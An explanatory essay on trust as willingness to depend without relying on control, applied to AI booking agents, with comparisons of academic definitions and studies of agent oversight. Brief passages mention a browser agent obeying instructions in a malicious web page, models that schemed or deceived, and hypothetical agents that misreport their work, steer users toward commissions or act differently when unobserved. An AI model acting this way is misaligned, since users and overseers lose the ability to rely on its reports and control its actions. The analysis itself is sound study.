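# Trust as willingness to depend without control, applied to AI systems

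## The definition of trust and the review it came from

Trust is a willingness to depend on another party when that party could do harm. Researchers in management, psychology, sociology and economics have studied it for decades, at first mostly between people or firms and later between people and machines. One well-known account adds the condition that a person who trusts does not rely on control over the other party. This condition is fairly easy to picture for two colleagues but harder to apply to an AI system or the company that runs one.

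A person with no time to plan a week in Lisbon might ask an AI agent to book the trip, giving it access to their email inbox and a payment card. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone as well as answering questions. The agent could pick the wrong dates, overpay, or forward a private message to a hotel. The person is the truster (most of the literature writes "trustor"). The trustee, the party they depend on, is the agent, the company that offers it (the provider), or both.

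### Sixty works and little agreement

This account of trust goes back to *The Meanings of Trust* (1996), in which McKnight and Chervany, two management scholars at the University of Minnesota, compared how sixty articles and books defined the word. Eighteen came from management and communication research, nineteen from sociology, economics and political science, and twenty-three from psychology and social psychology. They chose works that other scholars cited or that took an unusual view, and left out works that borrowed a definition or never gave one. The sample therefore collects distinct definitions but is a poor guide to how common each one was.

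Some authors treated trust as a personality trait, while others meant a belief about a particular person, a feeling, an act, or a property of institutions such as banking regulation. Thirty-six of the sixty works used more than one of these categories. Half of the works tied trust to attributes of the trustee, which McKnight and Chervany sorted into sixteen groups. Benevolence or caring had the most mentions, with fourteen, followed by competence and good intentions with ten each. McKnight and Chervany also checked dictionaries, where the entries for trust were longer than those for confidence or predictability but usually shorter than those for love.

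They thought the word "trust" covered several different things, so they split it into six linked concepts, three of which form a chain. Trusting beliefs are beliefs that the other party is trustworthy in the situation, which usually means benevolent, honest, competent or predictable. Trusting intention is being willing to depend on that party. Trusting behaviour is actually depending on them. Beliefs support the intention, and the intention leads to the behaviour, a pattern they took from a standard theory in social psychology. In the booking case, the person thinks the agent is good at finding flights and will not misuse the card (belief), is ready to let it book (intention), and types in the card number (behaviour). The chain can break at either link. For example, many people might think well of the agent and still not enter their card number.

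The remaining three concepts also influence the intention, but they come from outside the particular relationship. People differ in their general disposition to trust others. They can also decide to trust whoever they meet in a certain kind of situation. McKnight and Chervany call the third concept system trust, the belief that impersonal structures such as regulations, guarantees and contracts are in place and will make the venture succeed. A person who expects the bank to refund a fraudulent charge has some system trust, whatever they think of the agent.

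### Willingness to depend and its five elements

Trust as willingness to depend is the middle link of the chain. McKnight and Chervany call it trusting intention and define it as how far someone "is willing to depend on the other party" in a particular situation "with a feeling of relative security", even though "negative consequences are possible". They then list five elements: potential negative consequences, dependence, feelings of security, a specific situation, and lack of reliance on control. Oddly, the last element makes the account distinctive but appears only in the list, not in the one-sentence definition.

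Trust has no role unless harm is possible. If the agent had no card and only drafted an itinerary for the person to read, a mistake would waste a few minutes. McKnight and Chervany require some risk but do not set a minimum.

The review treats dependence as the reverse side of power, so anyone willing to depend on another party is willing to give that party power over them. With the booking agent this is almost literal, since it can spend the person's money and write in their name.

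Felt security means feeling safe and comfortable about depending. Someone who hands over the card and then refreshes their banking app every ten minutes out of dread is depending on the agent without trusting it in this sense. McKnight and Chervany regard felt security as the only emotional element of the five.

Trust is also specific to a situation. In their example, a patient trusts a doctor to treat an illness but not to fly an airliner. The traveller may trust the agent to book a hotel but not to answer their employer's emails. Attitudes to AI seem to vary in the same way. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey of 48,340 people, who trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources.

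That leaves control, which McKnight and Chervany describe as "attempting to ensure desired outcomes by trying to influence another". A party with enough power to coerce does not need to trust. McKnight and Chervany conclude that a supervisor who watches an employee by camera depends on the camera, and that "deterrence-based trust", where sanctions and rewards keep the other party in line, is not trust. If the traveller lets the agent book only because every payment waits for their approval, they depend on the approval step for payments. They might still trust the agent with the inbox, which has no such step.

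The condition allows some control. The truster "must not significantly depend on control mechanisms", and trusting behaviour takes place with little or no use of control. A spending limit that the person set up years ago and never thinks about would probably not cancel their trust. This element is also in some tension with system trust, because a guarantee or a regulation can influence what the trustee does just as a sanction can. McKnight and Chervany treat belief in such structures as a support for trust and reliance on control as a substitute for it, but it is not obvious where one becomes the other.

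McKnight and Chervany synthesized all of this from other scholars' definitions. They ran no experiment to test whether the five elements belong together, and they warned that a model built for two people might not fit every pair or situation. Applying it to a booking agent extends it beyond the case it was built for. An experiment in *Trust in Online Technology* came closer to the AI case. Its subjects had to depend on an intelligent software agent to finish a task on a website, and their trust in the software correlated strongly with their perception of its ability. The model behind the experiment also includes control, but it treats a perceived lack of control as part of what makes a situation require trust. McKnight and Chervany's condition concerns the truster's attitude, so a person can have control available and still trust, provided they do not rely on it.

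### Two neighbouring definitions

A year before McKnight and Chervany, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had published the definition on which much research about AI now draws. For them trust is one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the trustee to do some particular thing that matters to the truster, and is willing "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Three perceived qualities of the trustee support trust:

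- ability, the skills that count in the domain at hand;
- benevolence, a wish to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive;
- integrity, adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

The truster's general propensity to trust also matters. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person takes a risk if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and otherwise holds back. Trust is an attitude, and only acting on it exposes anyone to loss. McKnight and Chervany draw much the same distinction between intention and behaviour.

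Lee and See applied the idea to machines in their 2004 paper *Trust in automation*. Everett and colleagues quote its definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See's larger concern was people who rely on automation too much or too little, and they introduced three ways to assess trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) explains all three. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between systems or situations. A traveller's trust has low specificity if they let the agent file visa forms as readily as they let it book hotels, although it often gets visa forms wrong.

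| | McKnight and Chervany | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trust is | Willingness to depend | Willingness to be vulnerable | Attitude that an agent will help |
| Expectations about the trustee | A separate concept that leads to trust | Part of the definition | The core of the definition |
| Feeling of security | Necessary | Absent from the definition | Absent from the definition |
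| Control | The truster does not rely on it | Willingness does not hinge on the ability to use it | Absent from the definition |
| Who or what can be the trustee | Another person | A party that seems to act with volition | An agent, including an automated one |

A person who believes the agent would help them, but would never give it a card, trusts it by Lee and See's definition but not by the other two. The choice of definition therefore affects which questions a survey should include.

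The disagreement over predictability is milder. Mayer and colleagues leave it out of their three qualities because, they argue, a boss who always punishes people who bring him bad news is perfectly predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. McKnight and Chervany include predictability among the trusting beliefs, but they mean that a trustee's good will and competence do not waver, so the punitive boss would not meet their standard either.

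The two definitions differ more in how they describe control than in which cases they count as trust. Under McKnight and Chervany's definition, the traveller who hands over the card only because each payment needs their approval does not trust the agent. Mayer and colleagues would very likely agree, since they describe cooperation that rests on external controls as cooperation without trust, and they treat monitoring as evidence that someone is not taking a risk. A traveller who has a cancel button and ignores it trusts the agent under both definitions. The definitions differ on a traveller who would have handed over the card anyway but now reads the agent's log every evening for reassurance. Mayer and colleagues would count this as trust because the traveller's willingness does not depend on the log. McKnight and Chervany would have doubts, because the traveller's reassurance now comes from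 the log.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a state of the truster, while trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trustee that make trust in that party well founded. McKnight and Chervany reduce trustworthiness to being able and willing to act in the other person's best interests. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, either of which can occur without the other. A booking agent with a friendly manner and excellent reviews may still leak the contents of an inbox, and a careful, reliable one may put people off. Everett and colleagues point out that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program anyone's trust in it.

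Baltes and colleagues take from philosophy a distinction between well-grounded trust, which matches what the trustee is really like, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If the traveller relies on forged performance reports, their trust may be justified but not well grounded. Their trust is well grounded but unjustified if they pick an agent at random and it happens to deserve exactly the trust they give it.

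Reliance is the act of depending on something, with or without trust. An employee whose company has replaced its travel desk with an AI agent relies on the agent because nothing else is on offer. Many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants, as Baltes and colleagues note, and adopt them all the same. The gap runs the other way too: Everett and colleagues describe research in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Usage figures are weak evidence of trust for this reason. (Some philosophers hold that reliance is all anyone can have towards a machine, which is a separate dispute.)

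### The definition in European policy

The vocabulary of this research entered AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group had 52 members from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and universities, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose co-founder was a member. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, which describes the trustee. The group took its definition of trust from a 2018 article by Siau and Wang, and Wood (2026) quotes the definition in full in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. It defines trust as a set of "trusting beliefs" about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, as a "trusting intention", which is "the willingness of one party to depend on another in a risky situation", or as a combination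 of the two.

The terms are recognisably McKnight and Chervany's, with "integrity" in place of "honesty". They probably came through research on online shopping. Baltes and colleagues describe a 2002 model by McKnight and co-authors that joins beliefs about a web vendor's competence, benevolence and integrity to a willingness to depend on the vendor. By 2019, the definition had lost two of the five elements, the feeling of security and the lack of reliance on control. Because the borrowed definition uses "or", a favourable belief also counts as trust even without any willingness to depend.

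The loss of the condition about control matters most. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Oversight may well be worth requiring, but on McKnight and Chervany's account, to the extent that a user's confidence rests on the overseer, the user does not trust the system. The expert group's definition gives readers no reason to notice this.

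Wood's broader complaint is that the group took its definition from a single earlier work without analysing or developing it. He finds the AI Act no better, since it refers to trustworthy AI without any systematic account of what trusting an AI system involves. But he grants that the guidelines contain useful advice on design.

### Which definitions AI researchers use

McKnight and Chervany hoped that a shared set of concepts would let trust research accumulate. Fourteen years later, Premazzi, Castaldo and Zerbini (2010) reviewed research on business relationships in *The meaning(s) of trust* and still found little agreement. They wrote that scholars knew much better "what trust does than what trust is".

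*A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined 23 empirical studies published between 2011 and 2021. Only seven defined trust. Four of those used the definition by Mayer and colleagues, two used Lee and See's, and one used its own. Eight discussed the concept without defining it, and the other eight did neither.

Baltes and colleagues found that nearly all the information systems papers in their sample built on an established model of trust, as did roughly half of those in human-computer interaction. The models by Mayer and colleagues and by Lee and See appeared in both fields, while McKnight's 2002 model appeared only in information systems. In software engineering, by contrast, of 2,670 papers from leading venues between 2022 and 2024, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined it, and one referred to an established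 model. Some studies of coding assistants equated trust with the share of suggested code that developers accept. In McKnight and Chervany's terms, accepting code is at best trusting behaviour, and developers could equally be accepting it because they are in a hurry.

Many questionnaires also blur the concepts by combining answers about the system's qualities with answers about the respondent's own trust, as Everett and colleagues point out. One widely used twelve-item scale includes "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" next to "I am confident in the system". Everett and colleagues see little problem with this, because they think it is hard, and perhaps not even desirable, to separate expectations of a system from trust in it. But a single score cannot show whether people think well of a system or are willing to depend on it, and the booking case suggests that these can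 differ widely. Everett and colleagues also list a sixteen-item measure of trust in AI that counts feeling in control of the system's functions towards trust. A traveller who is at ease with the agent only because they can overrule it at every step could score high on that item, but McKnight and Chervany would say that the traveller does not trust it.

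## What it means to lack control over an AI system

A traveller who lets an AI agent book a week in Lisbon has some control over it. They can tell it to avoid early flights and can probably press a stop button, but they cannot inspect the model behind it or recall a message once it has reached a hotel. Whether this counts as lacking control depends on what control includes, and on whether "without control" describes the traveller's situation or their attitude.

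### Who can see, direct, stop and penalise

Control over another party can include observing what they do, directing it, stopping or undoing it, and penalising them for it. Strictly speaking, observing is a form of checking rather than control, because watching someone need not change what they do, but the other methods are hard to use without it. Employers and clients have long used these methods on people who act for them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that methods designed for people are poorly suited to AI agents.

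Three parties may share this control: the traveller who uses the agent, the travel company that deploys it, and another company whose model it is built on.

| | User | Deploying company | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Often a record of actions, sometimes the reasoning | Its own agents' activity, but not the model's workings | The model and its training, but only part of how others use it |
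| Direct | Instructions, and approvals where the product asks for them | Prompts, tools, permissions and triggers | Training, built-in limits and updates |
| Stop or undo | Usually a stop button; undoing depends on the action | Sometimes only by stopping every agent at once | Can withdraw a model, but not recall what an agent has sent |
| Penalise | Can leave, or claim against a company | Can change supplier, or claim under a contract | Can retrain the model, which is closer to directing it |

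*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented what 30 prominent agents offered at the end of 2025. It is based on public information and developers' replies, not on tests of the agents. Ten of the 30 gave users a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, and six gave only summarised reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

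Even a full trace of an agent's actions leaves much hidden from its user. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, note that AI methods often remain opaque as they become more accurate, so a record of what an agent did may not explain why. Volume is another problem. If an agent sends forty messages while its user makes lunch, the user could read them all but probably won't. Kolt adds that people often hire an agent because they lack some skill, which also makes it hard for them to judge the agent's work. Judging the work is even harder when someone adopted the system because it outperforms people.

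Directing an agent is somewhat easier. Users give it instructions, and some products ask for approval before acting. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, three command-line tools asked before editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. With one of those browser agents, the traveller would approve the payment but might never see the message to the hotel. Outsiders can sometimes direct an agent too. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could follow instructions in the text of a malicious web page.

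The provider can also change the model after people start depending on it. Almost all of the 30 agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one provider could affect many products at once. Nine agents let the customer choose between providers' models, but HubSpot's agent builder selected the model automatically. A traveller who tested an agent in spring may be depending on a different model by autumn without having agreed to the change.

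Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could run on their own. Users of Comet and one other browser agent could not easily step in until the task was over. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time, which is hard because these systems work so fast. Some agents can also create other agents to do part of the job, so stopping the original may not be enough.

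Penalties are the form of control that fits AI systems worst. A bonus or a fine works on people because they care about their own interests, and as Kolt points out, AI agents may have no self-interest. Developers could perhaps build some in, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it spent someone else's. Many failures also come from incompetence, which penalties don't fix. The traveller can still leave the service or demand a refund, but that penalizes the company rather than the agent.

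### Having no control and not relying on it

"Lack of control" can refer to the truster's situation, meaning that they have no control, or to their attitude, meaning that they do not rely on any control they may have. McKnight and Chervany mostly mean the attitude. They describe power as the potential for influence and control as the use of that potential, and they rule out significant dependence on control. But they also borrow a point about the situation from the political scientist William Riker, that a party able to coerce has no need to trust, even if it does not use that ability.

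Trust might require that one have no control, or only that one not rely on it. The example of the supervisor who watches an employee by camera does not separate these two readings, because she both has control and relies on it. A supervisor who inherited the camera from her predecessor, never looks at the footage and would happily see it go has control but does not rely on it. She can already trust her employee on the second reading, but the first implies that she cannot trust him until the camera is removed, which seems wrong.

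The example also assumes that the employee knows about the camera. Presumably he behaves because someone might see him and dock his pay. A supervisor could learn just as much from a hidden camera, but it wouldn't influence the employee, so by McKnight and Chervany's definition it would be a means of checking and not of control. An AI agent's activity log is closer to the hidden camera because the agent has no pay to lose, though the log may prompt the user to step in.

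A calculator is a harder case. Someone doing a tax return can direct it completely, switch it off at will and redo any sum by hand, so if trust requires having no control, this person does not trust the calculator. But people rarely redo the sums, even though a wrong figure could cost them money, so they easily meet the condition of not relying on control. Anyone who finds that condition too broad has to argue that a calculator is the wrong kind of thing to trust, which the control condition cannot settle.

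Suppose an agent rearranges a shared calendar, and a button restores the old version. One way to find out whether users rely on the button is to ask whether they would let the agent go ahead without it. Many people would probably say yes for lunches and no for board meetings, which fits the idea that trust depends on the situation. The button is an unusual kind of control because it doesn't influence the agent. It limits the harm a mistake can do, and possible harm is a separate element of the definition.

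The "without control" condition makes more sense as a condition on the truster's attitude when they hand over a task. If simply lacking control were enough, every user would meet the condition once an agent had sent an email that can't be recalled, even a user who had expected to see a draft first. That user never agreed to go without control, because they were relying on an approval step that did not exist. The situation still matters because it determines how much the truster can lose if their willingness was misplaced.

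Mayer and colleagues are among those who define trust as a willingness that does not depend on control. Peters and Visser see a gap in this definition, because such willingness does not help anyone recognise when an AI system is wrong. They propose that users also need some healthy distrust, which they treat as a separate attitude rather than just a low level of trust. On that view, a person could trust the booking agent and still check the itinerary.

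### Whether control displaces trust or supports it

Researchers who study organisations have argued for decades about whether more of either trust or control means less of the other. *Trust and Control Interrelations* (Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema) reviews the dispute. On the substitution view, people need formal control when trust is low and less of it when trust is high. On the complementary view, trust and control can strengthen each other. For instance, clear rules and measures build a track record by which people can judge one another.

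McKnight and Chervany hold that control can substitute for trust, so they advise managers to depend on a subordinate a little more over time while checking up on them less. Heavy control suggests to subordinates that nobody trusts them, so they withhold information, and the manager responds with more control.

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis returned to their model in 2007 and treated trust and control as alternative ways of dealing with risk that people can combine. When the risk is greater than the trust, controls can make up the difference. But they warned that very strong controls hinder trust, partly because people then credit good conduct to the controls and not to the trustee.

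Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, considered alliances between firms, where either partner might exploit the other. They argued that the confidence a firm needs in its partner's cooperation has two distinct sources, trust and control, which add to each other. The traveller's confidence might likewise come partly from the agent's record and partly from the approval step for payments.

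The kind of control may matter more than the amount. According to Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, the same two scholars argued in 2001 that formal control can undermine trust, because strict rules leave people no room to decide what works best, but that shared goals and norms can support it. A test on long-term supply agreements between Turkish pharmacies and drug warehouses confirmed both claims. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, argue that control can even create trust in the trustee if it makes the trustee more willing or more effective. They distinguish control that aims to prevent a mistake from control that limits the damage afterwards. An approval step before payment is preventive, while the calendar's restore button is corrective.

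The evidence does not clearly favour either view. In an earlier study, Costa found that members of work teams who trusted each other monitored each other less, as the substitution view predicts. But Bijlsma-Frankema and a colleague found that subordinates had more trust in managers who monitored more. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema conclude that there is no consistent evidence that trust and formal control substitute for each other. In a later introduction to the field, *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, Lumineau, Long and colleagues still treat the relation as unsettled and ask how trust and control affect each other over time.

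Part of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether confidence that rests on control counts as trust. It does not under McKnight and Chervany's definition. The second, which is empirical, is whether using control now makes people more or less willing to do without it later. The definition is compatible with either answer.

Findings about how control affects trust between people may not all apply to AI agents. Control can damage trust between people because it feels demeaning, but that is no reason to expect software to work worse under supervision. With agents, as with people, it can be hard to tell whether good behavior is due to the agent or to the control, though this depends on the type of control. If an agent works within a spending limit, its user learns little about what it would have spent without one. An approval step is more informative because the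 user sees each proposed payment before deciding. After a hundred sensible proposals, the user might reasonably drop the step, based on evidence the step itself provided. This only works if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is approving its choices.

### A formula for the trust a situation requires

Detweiler and Broekens put the relation between control and trust into a formula in *Trust in Online Technology*:

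T = G(1 − C)((1 − A) + (1 − B)) − Tp

T is how much trust a person needs before depending on the trustee. G is how much the goal matters to them, and C is how much control they think they have. A and B are the ability and benevolence they see in the trustee, and Tp is their general propensity to trust. The formula comes without units, so suppose every input runs from 0 to 1. The traveller badly wants the trip (G = 1), sees fairly high benevolence (B = 0.7) and has a slight propensity to trust (Tp = 0.1).

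| Perceived control and ability | Calculation | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| No control, able agent (C = 0, A = 0.8) | 1 × 1 × (0.2 + 0.3) − 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Some control, able agent (C = 0.5, A = 0.8) | 1 × 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3) − 0.1 | 0.15 |
| No control, doubtful agent (C = 0, A = 0.4) | 1 × 1 × (0.6 + 0.3) − 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Some control, doubtful agent (C = 0.5, A = 0.4) | 1 × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3) − 0.1 | 0.35 |
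| Full control, able agent (C = 1, A = 0.8) | 1 × 0 × (0.2 + 0.3) − 0.1 | −0.10 |

Because the formula multiplies doubt by lack of control, the same increase in control lowers the requirement more for an agent whose ability is in doubt (by 0.45) than for an able one (by 0.25). With full control the requirement falls below zero, which presumably means that no trust is needed, as Riker argued. C stands for the power the truster thinks they have, whether or not they use it, so a user who ignores the undo button and one who relies on it get the same value of C.

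The formula has some odd results. Setting A to 0 gives the highest requirement of all, although Detweiler and Broekens write that trust isn't needed when the truster is certain the trustee is unable, since the truster will look for someone else. They also leave out benevolence when the trustee is a piece of technology, because they hold that technology has no intentions. If the traveller drops that term, the trust required in the first row falls from 0.40 to 0.10, because there is no goodwill to doubt. This might suit a program that runs on its own, but the company behind a booking agent does have intentions.

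To test the model, Detweiler and Broekens built a website that looked like an online investment service and told visitors that a software agent would invest their money. Some visitors could use an undo function to change the amount before committing it, and others could not. The site also attributed the agent's past results either to a verified source or to the software itself, to vary how sure visitors felt about the agent's ability. Only 26 people, spread over four groups, finished the questionnaire.

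Neither manipulation had a significant effect on anything measured. The groups were very small, and more than half of the participants spent less than a minute on the main screen, so many may have missed the undo function. Across all 26 participants, trust rose with perceived ability (a correlation of 0.61) and fell with perceived risk (−0.68). Detweiler and Broekens take these correlations as support for the model, but they report no such correlation for control. The questionnaire also measured how much trust people had, while the formula concerns how much they need. The control term therefore still has only argument to support it, and is about as well supported as it was before the experiment.

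### Twenty students and an email

A more recent study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), used an agent more like the booking agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They asked it to find a tuition deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

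Average trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Students' desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. The assignment check was designed to have the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file, yet its ratings resembled those of the low-stakes tasks. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone did not make students withdraw trust. They think trust more likely fell for the email because it could not be taken back and another person would see it.

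All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation step, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without their authorisation. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. A milder version appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it.

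These results fit the view that trust is about attitude. Many of the students seem to have counted on having the final say, which this version of OpenClaw did not give them, so handing over the email is weak evidence that they were willing to go without control. They were more willing to let the agent act without their approval when it only searched or advised, probably because they could still decide what to do with the answer.

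The study cannot show which feature of the email mattered because, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, the email and the assignment check differed in several ways. They classed both tasks as irreversible, but the agent sent the email itself and only recommended a file for the assignment, leaving the student to submit it. Trust may have depended on who took the last step. The students also rated the email as the least successful task (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), and weaker output could explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with one agent, in a test environment where the email reached only a test account.

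Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. These features might well make them more willing to use the agent for email, but a student who agreed to use it only because of the prompt would be relying on the prompt, just as the traveller relies on the approval step.

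## Why dependence without control invites opportunism

People may ask for previews and confirmation prompts only to catch mistakes. Economists also see such safeguards as protection against opportunism, because a trustee who is free to exploit a truster sometimes will.

### What counts as opportunism

The economist Oliver Williamson made opportunism central to transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements and why people handle some exchanges by contract and others inside a firm. *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) defines opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". A shop that charges the highest price it can get is merely self-interested, because guile involves conduct such as lying, cheating, hiding relevant facts, or keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. In each of these cases, the trustee gains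 by using information or freedom of action that the truster cannot monitor.

Williamson needs the concept of opportunism because no contract can cover every eventuality. This wouldn't matter if people could rely on a general promise to disclose what they know and to cooperate when something unforeseen happens. Travellers could simply tell a booking agent to act in their best interests. But as Klein (2006) explains in *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, if some people break such promises when it suits them, nobody can assume that a partner will keep their word unless safeguards are in place.

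Plenty goes wrong without any guile. Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, describes a British assistant in an American company who brought a document to her boss's attention. The boss told her to "post it", meaning on the notice board, and she mailed it. Hodgson argues that an instruction can go astray when someone puts an intention into words, when the other person interprets them, when that person decides how far to comply, and when their actions turn out differently from what they expected. Opportunism can enter only at the decision about complying, and even there the person may have a moral objection instead. The booking agent could let the traveller down in similar ways:

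- Error: the traveller types 5/6, meaning 5 June, and the agent books 6 May.
- Incompetence: the agent cannot work out which fares include a suitcase.
- Open disagreement: the agent refuses to book an unlicensed apartment and explains why.
- Opportunism: the agent books a dearer hotel that pays the provider a commission, and describes it as the best value.

When a partner fails, the person depending on them may find it hard to tell whether the cause was an accident, a lack of skill or bad intentions. Klein Woolthuis, Hillebrand and Nooteboom (2002) point out in *Trust and Formal Control in Interorganizational Relationships* that an opportunistic partner is unlikely to admit it and will blame an accident. But the right response depends on the cause. A partner who lacks skill needs help, while one with bad intentions needs better incentives or a warning.

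### The argument and its premises

The argument that trust exposes people to opportunism has four premises:

1. The truster depends on the trustee for something that matters.
2. The truster cannot direct the trustee or fully observe what it does.
3. The trustee knows more than the truster about the task and has some freedom in how to do it.
4. The trustee's aims may diverge from the truster's.

If all four hold, the trustee can gain at the truster's expense, and the truster may not find out in time to prevent it.

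Anyone who acts on a willingness to depend does depend, so dependence is the safest premise. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman retells a story about Hambros, a London merchant bank. A Norwegian shipowner phoned to say that a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000. Within minutes, the manager had a bank in Amsterdam pay the yard, and nobody signed anything. Coleman observes that trusting someone gives them resources they could use for their own benefit. A traveller does the same by giving an AI agent access to their payment card and inbox.

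The premise about control has to describe the truster's actual situation, because an attitude alone doesn't expose anyone to loss. If a bank refunds fraudulent charges, its customers have some protection even if they never think about it, and they can trust the agent as much as anyone else does. Someone can therefore trust in McKnight and Chervany's sense and still be fairly safe. The argument applies to people who lack effective control, or who have it but wouldn't notice when to use it.

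Many users of AI agents are in that position. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why people who delegate to an agent built on a language model cannot fully observe it. The agent has read material that the delegator has not. Some people have access to the numbers that determine its behaviour, but hardly anyone can work out what they do in combination. The agent usually explains a decision afterwards, and the explanation may leave out much of the reasoning that produced it. The paper mostly discusses one AI agent supervising others, but a traveller has the same problem when an agent reads sixty pages of listings and shows them three hotels.

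LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains that in the standard economic model, a person who knows everything the trustee knows can in theory write a contract that makes the trustee act in that person's interest, even if the two want different things. If their knowledge is unequal, the trustee can act against the person's wishes by accident, even if both want the same thing. And even if the traveller discovers what happened, they may be unable to prove it to a court or regulator.

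The premise about diverging aims is the most disputed when the trustee is an AI system. LaCroix holds that such a system has no inherent values, so conflicts arise because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues think that agents can acquire goals nobody gave them, and cite experiments in which models schemed or deceived. Intentions may matter less than the word "guile" suggests. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, argues that a system which maximises some measure of success will exploit cooperative partners if the measure ignores trust and other people's welfare. For example, a booking agent trained only to increase sales could mislead travellers even if it has no intentions.

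The premise is much easier to defend for the company behind the agent. Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, compared trusting an AI system's decisions to trusting a climbing rope, and thought corporations were perhaps clearer examples of artificial decision makers. AI agents have become much more capable since then, but the point about companies still holds. A provider can earn commissions or save on computing at the traveller's expense. Klein Woolthuis and colleagues add that competition can push a firm into opportunism even if its staff would rather behave well.

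The argument is valid and its premises often hold, but it shows only that the trustee can exploit the truster, not how often this happens. The misread instructions Hodgson describes would also be a reason for some supervision, even among people who never cheat.

### Adverse selection, moral hazard and hold-up

One way a trustee can take advantage, which economists call adverse selection, is to hide something before the agreement. Rauba and colleagues use the standard example of used cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is defective. Buyers therefore pay only what an average car is worth, and owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose an AI provider knows from its tests that its agent mishandles connecting flights, and demonstrates it only on direct ones. Travellers who can't tell careful agents from careless ones won't pay extra for care, so careful providers may leave the market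 or stop taking care.

Moral hazard concerns hidden action after an agreement. Rauba and colleagues imagine a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The miner slacks on a fixed wage, so the owner can expect $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner can expect about $1,433 after paying the bonus. The booking agent might similarly stop after the first page of hotels and report that it compared them all, saving its provider computing costs.

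Hold-up can follow when one party has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. Suppose a small travel company spends $20,000 fitting its booking system to one provider's agent, after the provider assures it that prices will stay reasonable. The provider then raises its fees. Switching would cost the company another $20,000, so the provider can collect nearly that much extra before leaving becomes worthwhile. Dependence and a gap in the contract are enough for hold-up to occur, even when the company can see exactly what is happening.

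Williamson counts adverse selection and moral hazard as forms of opportunism, but he thinks these technical terms make familiar misconduct sound arcane. He also thinks they are too narrow, because they leave out conduct such as provoking the other side into breaching a contract.

### How often people exploit trust

Williamson writes that most people are engaged in "business-as-usual" with little or no thought of opportunism. His critics Lumineau and Verbeke (2016) go further, citing a study of contracting at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN used short-term contracts for work that required specialised investments, which by Williamson's theory should have encouraged hold-up. It did not, apparently because the suppliers could learn from the work over the long term and a community of scientists surrounded it.

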